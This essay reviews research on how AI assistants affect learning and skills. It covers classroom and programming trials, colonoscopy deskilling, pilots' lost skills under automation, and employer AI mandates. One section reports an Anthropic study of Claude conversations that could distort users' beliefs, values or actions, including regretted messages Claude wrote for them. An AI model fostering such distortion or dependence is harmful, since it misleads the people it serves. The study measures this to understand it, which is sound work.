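Learners have to be tested without the AI assistant, because it can raise their marks without teaching them anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse the two. Its example is a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported a rise in academic performance, of 0.7 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 randomised trials that all tested learners without AI, and found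 an average gain of 0.19. The two analyses cover different studies, so the type of test may explain only part of the gap. The typical education trial with a standardised test finds a gain of about 0.1, so 0.19 is a good result, while 0.7 would be extraordinary for any teaching method.

An average gain of 0.19 is hard to reconcile with the claim that assistants generally stop people learning, but some of the trials in that average had bad results.

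### Copying answers in a maths class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known of these trials, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

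The researchers assigned whole classes at random to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4, with little instruction beyond helping with the problem. The rest had a guided tutor that used the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and directions to ask for the student's own working, give hints and never reveal the full solution.

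The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results, shown here as marks out of 100 after adjustment for differences such as earlier grades:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the tutor made no significant difference.

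The students were probably copying the chatbot's answers without reading them closely. Most of their messages just asked for the answer or repeated the question. The chatbot's arithmetic slips also lowered their practice marks about as much as its errors of logic did, although the slips should have been easier to catch. Students don't seem to have been harmed by learning wrong methods from it. When the researchers asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, ten times each, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, but students did no worse on exam problems that matched the ones where its reasoning tended to fail. If they were copying, the more accurate models of 2026 wouldn't solve the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

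Students who used the guided tutor got more than double the practice marks of students without AI, but learned no more. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected them to learn more. The tutor differed from the chatbot both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding them mattered more, but the trial didn't test the two differences separately.

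Students were poor judges of how the tools affected their learning. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. A school would probably have bought both products if it had relied on practice marks and student surveys.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn at work copy too, as teenagers do with homework. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a software library for running several processes at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

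The programmers who had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in this result. The papers on both trials report a loss of 17 per cent, but they measure it differently. The Turkish students scored about 5 marks out of 100 lower, which is 17 per cent of the comparison group's average of 32. The programmers scored 17 marks lower. In standard deviations, the programmers' loss was nearly four times as large.

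The assistant made no significant difference to how long people took, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to learn it to fix them, and they miss that practice when an assistant gets the code right the first time.

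Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24 |
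| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |

The twelve people who asked for explanations averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. So people could use the assistant and still learn, though hardly anyone learned more than they would have without it. The score of 86 per cent comes from just two people.

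Participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study the Trio library. A programmer who expected to use it for the next year might have asked more questions.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistance affects people's willingness to keep trying, in three online experiments of about 15 minutes each with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with an assistant whose instructions already contained the solutions. The assistant was removed without warning for the last three problems. People who had been using it solved 57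 per cent of those problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that was much easier to pass with an assistant. The second experiment used a short test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger, at 76 per cent against 89, and people who had lost the assistant skipped 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for the others.

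Ten minutes of help is very unlikely to have made anyone forget how fractions work. The people without an assistant may simply have been warmed up, since they had just practised on a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that working alone feels harder. This is plausible, but people may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and there was no penalty for skipping a problem.

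In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. This resembles the programmers' results, but the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89 per cent, while people who never had one solved 77 per cent. Neither group used an assistant, so the 12-point difference must come mostly from the kind of person who turns help down. That difference is as large as the gap between people who asked for answers and people without an assistant. The test beforehand found no significant difference between these groups, but it had only three easy problems.

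Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), at MIT, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt". In a final session, some of the ChatGPT users wrote without it and remained less engaged. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session, including some who were switching to ChatGPT.

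Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the MIT study, argue for a more conservative reading, citing the small sample and problems with the analysis of the brain recordings. Even if the recordings are sound, they are weak evidence of harm. Like the scans of people following directions, they mostly show that people's brains are less active when a machine does some of the work. Participants' trouble recalling their essays is more informative, since someone who can't remember her own essay probably hasn't learned much from writing it.

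### Trials in which assistants helped

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont, and its results were nearly the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without AI were somewhat better too.

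The results a week later are statistically weaker and could just barely be due to chance. Some students also broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the group with AI, but nobody did a week later. Leaving out everyone who admitted to breaking the rules cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

Other trials tested tools that teachers or researchers had set up for learning. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had undergraduates study one physics topic with an AI tutor and another in an active learning class, where students work on problems together. According to Harvard Gazette (2024), the instructors had written instructions for every lesson before the trial so that the tutor would behave like an experienced teacher. The students learned more with the tutor. Active learning usually beats lectures, so this was a demanding comparison, but the trial covered only two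 lessons and the students took the tests immediately afterward.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered secondary-school students six weeks of after-school English lessons in which teachers guided their use of Microsoft Copilot. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than students outside the programme. The other students had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the assistant from that of more teaching. The result is still encouraging for places short of teachers, if schools there could run such lessons with an assistant but not without one.

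*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM drafted before a student saw it, and approved the vast majority unchanged. Students with this help solved 66 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for students with human tutors alone. But students moved between types of support during the trial, and the tutors may have picked up techniques from LearnLM and used them in their other sessions.

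Researchers have also tested written help that students can't reply to. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and by about 2 per cent with none. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' help was small enough to be due to chance.

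Inexperienced workers can also learn from an assistant. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) discusses a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during customer conversations. With the software, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most. When the software broke down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. The breakdowns weren't part of a planned experiment, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it comes from ordinary work.

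*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults with less education kept a modest part of their gains after losing access to the AI, and nobody did measurably worse. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning, because the follow-up came immediately after the task and didn't require people to apply the same skills to a new task.

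*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten programming studies and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The uncertainty range ran from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with slight harm or moderate benefit. Some of the studies let students use the AI during the test, which makes the average even harder to interpret.

### What the learner leaves to the assistant

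Many researchers reconcile these results by asking whether an assistant replaces the learner's effort or prompts more of it. Contractor and Reyes model this distinction for students who learn from both reading and writing. A student who uses the assistant as a tutor learns more from each minute of reading, but one who has it write the essay no longer needs to understand the subject to hand in a good one, so she reads and writes less. Whether AI helps on average depends on which effect is larger.

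Their chat records fit the model. Among students who used the AI, 61 per cent only worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent only had it do the work. Most of the rest did both. Those who only had it do the work handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were slightly worse. There were only about half a dozen students in this group, and again they had chosen how to use the AI.

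Tsipursky points out that the effort explanation is still a hypothesis, because the trials he compares didn't randomly vary what learners did with the advice. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that come closer to doing so, by randomly steering some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, this raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four simply required students to take notes. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor that gave step-by-step support than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that a structured learning system beat a plain assistant by 0.56 standard deviations on an immediate test. These comparisons show that the way people use AI matters, but a better way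 of using it could still be worse than a textbook.

Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2025 Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters, either alone or with an AI tool. Those with the tool put in less effort, yet afterwards they wrote better letters without it than those who had practised alone. Just seeing an AI-written example also helped. Extra effort didn't help in Shen and Tamkin's study, where programmers who typed out the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it in.

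People can learn most of what they need to write a cover letter by reading a good one, but they learn almost nothing about how to solve the next maths problem from seeing the answer to the last. They seem to learn when they take in what a later test will require, whether they work it out or study a good example. An assistant does harm when it lets them finish a task without doing either.

If that is right, the results should depend heavily on what learners are trying to achieve. The Middlebury students could win money for correct answers, and few of them left all the work to the AI. Participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment had no such incentive, and 61 per cent of those with an assistant said they mainly asked it for answers. Ordinary students may fall in between. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering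 students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut. If the benefit of an assistant does depend largely on motivation, students who care only about the grade would lose most.

### From one lesson to several years

Contractor and Reyes held study time fixed, and they don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Outside a laboratory, students often use an assistant precisely to finish sooner. Total learning is roughly

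learning = learning per hour × hours spent

so a tool can raise the first and still reduce the total. Their own figures give a rough idea of the balance. Between the test at the start and the test a week later, scores rose by about 19 percentage points without AI and by about 23 with it. If learning is proportional to time, students with AI would have matched the others in about five-sixths of the time. Anyone who used it to cut her study time by more than a sixth would have learned less.

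Some evidence suggests that students do cut their time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses records from ALEKS, an online system for learning mathematics (3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE*). After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on such problems in supervised tests. A trial among Chinese secondary-school students, which Contractor and Reyes cite, found a similar pattern. The loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well.

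The ALEKS study isn't an experiment, and four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the system. ChatGPT also arrived while schools were still recovering from the pandemic. The study deals with much of this by comparing problems that AI can easily solve with other problems, since a general decline should affect both. It is probably the best evidence so far of what happens when students use AI as they please for years, and its results match those of the trials in which students copied answers. Sina Rismanchian, one of its authors, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing might be happening in "writing, science, everything", but the study covers only mathematics.

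Nobody has yet followed randomly assigned learners for years. In one of the longer trials, a 12-week chess programme by Poulidis and colleagues, players improved less when they could ask the AI for advice whenever they liked than when it gave tips only at key moments. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy before they received help didn't measurably improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using AI declined from week to week.

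These results suggest that harm might build up, but short trials can't show whether it usually does. Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students, propose a cycle in which handing over work weakens a student's ability, which leads her to hand over more. Harm could also shrink if people learn to use assistants better. Over the four sessions in Turkey, students with the guided tutor increasingly attempted problems themselves and asked it for help, while students with the open chatbot mostly kept asking for answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies. Comparisons between studies can easily miss an effect, though, and they reveal little about durations that none of the studies covered.

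The tools have also changed since most of these trials. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to write their questions and put the code into their own files. An agent that codes and tests leaves a programmer less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning further. But a better model can give better explanations to anyone who asks for them.

A trial that lasted years would need a comparison group of students who learn without AI, and they are becoming hard to find. More than 80 per cent of Middlebury students used AI by the spring of 2025. Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep people from using it even in a one-hour experiment. In their first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it.

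## What happens to skills and judgement people already have

A doctor with decades of experience has little to learn from a tool that does part of her job, but using it may weaken her skills. The most direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the bowel and removes any that might turn into cancer.

### Doctors who search for polyps

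*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI was a single-purpose image tool that marked possible growths on the screen, not a general assistant. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

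The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

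Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. They cite two experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a polyp detector was running. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays found less when they expected a computer to help.

However, the study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced.

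A change in Polish health policy is harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors hurried. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as it would have if those clinics had just had an unusually good autumn, but it fell at all four.

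With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. The rate across all examinations therefore fell from 28.4 to about 24 per cent after the clinics began using a tool meant to raise it. If the tool caused that fall, this would be a small case of counterproductivity. But the figures would look the same if that winter's patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. They may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that a change could easily have gone undetected.

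The closest study to a replication found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma of any size (Polish study) or a polyp at least 5 mm across (Norwegian study), so only the changes within each row are comparable.

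| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

These results contradict the Polish ones less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also didn't help them find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to its marks and had little reason to stop searching on their own.

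The tests also differed in timing, because the Norwegian doctors knew the tool was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors still had the ability to spot adenomas, and their decline was more like that of the people who remembered less trivia when they expected a computer to save it. Patients examined on days when the tool was off would still have been more likely to have an adenoma missed.

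Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. The study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The benefits of AI detection tools are also uncertain. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra growths they detect are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancer or deaths.

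### Support agents when the software fails

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software broke down, for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, the agents seem to have kept some of the improvement they had made while using it.

Compared with before the agents had AI, customer chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the software was working and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. It would be odd if agents really did better without the suggestions. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had simpler problems.

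The pattern over time is more convincing than the size of the effect. Agents who lost the software three months after getting it were much faster than they had been at the start, but those who lost it after one month were not. The improvement also appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access. More time in the job should have helped both groups, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although people who take advice may also learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted during outages, not whether the agents solved the problem.

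The software helped weaker agents most. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell slightly among the best agents, yet they followed more of its suggestions over the months. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, where customer ratings rose most for the lowest-rated agents and fell for the highest-rated.

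These falls are in performance with the software's help, so they don't show that good agents lost any ability. A good agent may send an adequate suggestion because writing a better reply takes more effort. Even if agents keep their skills, the company could lose something, because the software learns from the best agents' conversations and will have less to learn from if they stop writing their own replies.

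### Why a suggested reply may teach more than a marked polyp

The agents still had to think about the suggestions. They followed only 38 per cent on average, and saw how customers reacted when they did. Over several months they could pick up good habits, such as pausing to recap the problem, and use them when the software was down. By contrast, a mark on a screen shows a doctor where to look without showing her how to find the spot herself.

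The less experienced Norwegian doctors fit this explanation. They found more polyps with the marks, but their detection rate returned to about its starting level once the marks were removed, after adjustment for which doctor did each examination. Using the tool neither improved their own skill much nor obviously harmed it, though some of them did so few examinations in the last period that the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

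The users in the two studies also differed. The agents who gained most were new to the job, while the Polish doctors had been practising for 28 years on average and had more skill to lose. Neither study gave the same people both kinds of help, so it's hard to know how much of the contrast comes from the tool and how much from the user. A general assistant can give either kind, by showing a junior lawyer how an expert would word a clause or by checking the whole contract for her.

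### What pilots forget

For more than fifty years, researchers have been studying how pilots lose skills. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing calculations in their heads and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

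Airline pilots fly regularly but spend much of that time supervising automatic systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The researchers took away the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to move the controls. Most pilots flew acceptably, though only two said they ever practised without either. As they approached the airport area, they strayed from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot.

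The pilots did much worse without the computer that follows the route and works out what comes next. Of the 16, 15 made at least one significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Nearly all the pilots could still tune and follow the radio beacons that the computer had replaced. Their serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart and work out what to do next. None of them ever practised navigating without the computer.

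Casner and colleagues also secretly introduced faults and switched off the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had a working one. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until an alarm warned that the aircraft was about to stall.

The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much ability each had lost. But the pilots had all trained to navigate by radio beacon, and the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after a break, found a similar pattern. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. This is plausible, but less attentive pilots may have been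 worse navigators to begin with.

Handling skills fade too, although more slowly. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. This test measured average deviations, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so pilots may become imprecise well before they become dangerous. But in a test reported by Gillen (2010), 30 airline pilots who believed their skills were still good flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five fell below the American certification standard.

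These studies suggest that pilots who have learned to handle an aircraft well need only occasional practice at it, but that navigation and diagnosing faults need frequent practice. None of the studies establishes how many hours are enough. The practice also has to be varied. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's refresher training coped no better with the simulated faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

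Some pilots avoid practising manual flying on real flights because the airline's monitoring system might flag their mistakes, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The airline and the automation both contribute to the loss, because the airline has made it risky for pilots to use a skill they still have. This is close to what Illich meant when he blamed institutions for paralysing what people do for themselves.

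The pilots' experience is worrying for people who supervise AI agents, because an agent takes over the work of keeping track of a task and figuring out what went wrong. A programmer who lets an agent write most of her code might remember the programming language for years but soon become worse at following what a large program does. This extrapolates from pilots, but it seems a better guess than assuming all her skills would fade at the same rate.

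### Knowing when to check

The pilots who followed the broken altimeter still knew how to read the working one, but they failed to compare the two. People who use AI assistants also need to know when to check, and they can get this wrong without having lost any other skill.

In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, published a survey of 319 people who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and producing work to checking and adapting what the AI produced.

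The survey can't show that AI weakens critical thinking, though claims that it does often start from it. It asked people how much they had thought, and people are poor judges of this sort of thing, as the Turkish students and Gillen's pilots were. It also asked only once, so it can't show a decline. Trust in the AI might make people think less, but people might also trust it most on tasks that need little thought. For example, someone who skims an AI-written meeting invitation is probably right to think less about it.

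Experiments give better evidence that trusting AI can lead people into mistakes. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, those who used it worked faster and produced better answers. On another task, which the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants using AI were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The effect appeared while they were using the tool, so they hadn't lost any knowledge. The AI of 2026 would probably solve that problem. But more reliable assistants give people less reason to check, so users might miss a larger share of the mistakes even as assistants make fewer of them.

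### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

People also ask assistants what to think of their partners and how to run their lives. *Who's in Charge?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or have them act against their values. Anthropic, which makes Claude and took part in the research, gives these approximate rates:

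| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the last row, a mild case is a user who asks whether to send a message now, and a severe case is one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, users seemed severely dependent on Claude, for example by saying they couldn't get through the day without it.

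About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone who has fifty conversations a month and lets Claude settle a family quarrel in one of them adds little to the rate, but that conversation may matter more to her than the other forty-nine.

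Confirmed cases of harm were rarer than the potential cases in the table. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs and acted on them in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and of having acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always come back to say so.

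Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but users who had acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, but a change in who leaves ratings could explain it.

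Claude itself classified the conversations, which is a weakness. More than 95 per cent of its classifications fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test because there were only four levels, including "none". The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgement was getting worse.

*Who's in Charge?* separates this kind of harm from deskilling. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may have lost nothing that matters to her. Someone who writes well can still send an AI-written message that doesn't express what she means. But the two problems may overlap in some of the conversations, where users asked Claude for every reply to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 exchanges, including how many hours to wait before sending it. A shy person might learn from this how to start a conversation, much as the support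 agents learned from suggested replies. But if he sends each message as written and comes straight back for the next, he gets little practice at working out what he wants to say.

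## Whether people can still choose to do without an AI assistant

Someone who thinks an assistant is weakening her judgement can stop using it, unless she would lose a job, a grade or access to a service by stopping. If she would lose one of these by doing without any assistant at all, she is in much the same position as a pedestrian in Los Angeles, where the dominance of cars makes it hard to get around on foot.

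### Why a billion users prove little

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in total by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users a month later, after gaining 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people use both, and someone who uses Gemini only once a month counts as a user.

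These numbers can't show whether anyone has to use an assistant. A great many people listen to recorded music, but nobody loses a job for not listening to it. A radical monopoly can also have few users at any one time. Few people arrange a funeral in a given year, yet Illich thought Mexican families were losing the choice to do it themselves.

A better test is how people get on without the product as more of their neighbours, colleagues and competitors adopt it. Let p be the share of other people who use an assistant for some purpose. U(p) is how well a person does with an assistant, and N(p) is how well she does without one. The penalty for not using it is

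P(p) = U(p) − N(p)

We need to check whether P is above zero, whether N falls as p rises, and whether P grows as p rises. The second check matters most, since P can be large simply because the assistant is good. Suppose a translator earns £30,000 a year without software and a colleague starts earning £40,000 with it. The translator has missed a gain but is no worse off than before. If agencies then cut their rates to what software users will accept, and her income falls to £20,000, N has fallen. If the gap also widens with each new user, each adoption gives the remaining non-users more reason to adopt, as in Gabriel Dupuy's model of driving.

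### Employers who count AI use

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now a basic expectation of everyone. Willison (2025) reproduces part of the memo. Lütke wrote that employees were "welcome to try" to opt out of learning to use AI, but that he could not see this working out. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, and Fortune (2025) reports that it would also make time for AI in its monthly business reviews.

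Two months later, the head of Microsoft's developer division told managers to consider AI use when reviewing staff. According to *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025), Microsoft was considering formal metrics but had not yet adopted them.

Some companies went further in 2026. Accenture, a consulting firm with nearly 800,000 employees, began recording how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week. The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage* quotes an internal email that calls use of the tools "a visible input to talent discussions". The policy has some exemptions (TechRepublic, *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption*, 2026). But *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Accenture's chief executive said failure to use AI could cost workers a promotion or even their job. Meta made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation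 for its staff, according to Fortune (2026), and managers in the Amazon group that includes Ring doorbells had to show how AI helped them do more without adding staff.

Counting log-ins rewards people for opening a tool, whether or not it helps. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. This is a fairly pure form of compulsory consumption, because the worker gains nothing from the product except her employer's approval. The people who set the rules may also have a more favourable view of AI than those who must follow them. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers don't agree.

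All these mandates come from individual companies, mostly in technology and consulting, and there is little representative evidence on how common they are. In August 2026, only 26 per cent of American employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Employers can't easily enforce a rule they haven't communicated, so strict mandates probably cover fewer than a quarter of employees. Vaguer expectations may cover more. *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’* (Dobson, 2026) describes a report which found that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees.

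One employer's mandate is not a radical monopoly if staff can find similar work elsewhere. It would become part of one if most employers in an occupation had the same rule, as with the shoes in Illich's example.

### What happens to workers who don't use AI

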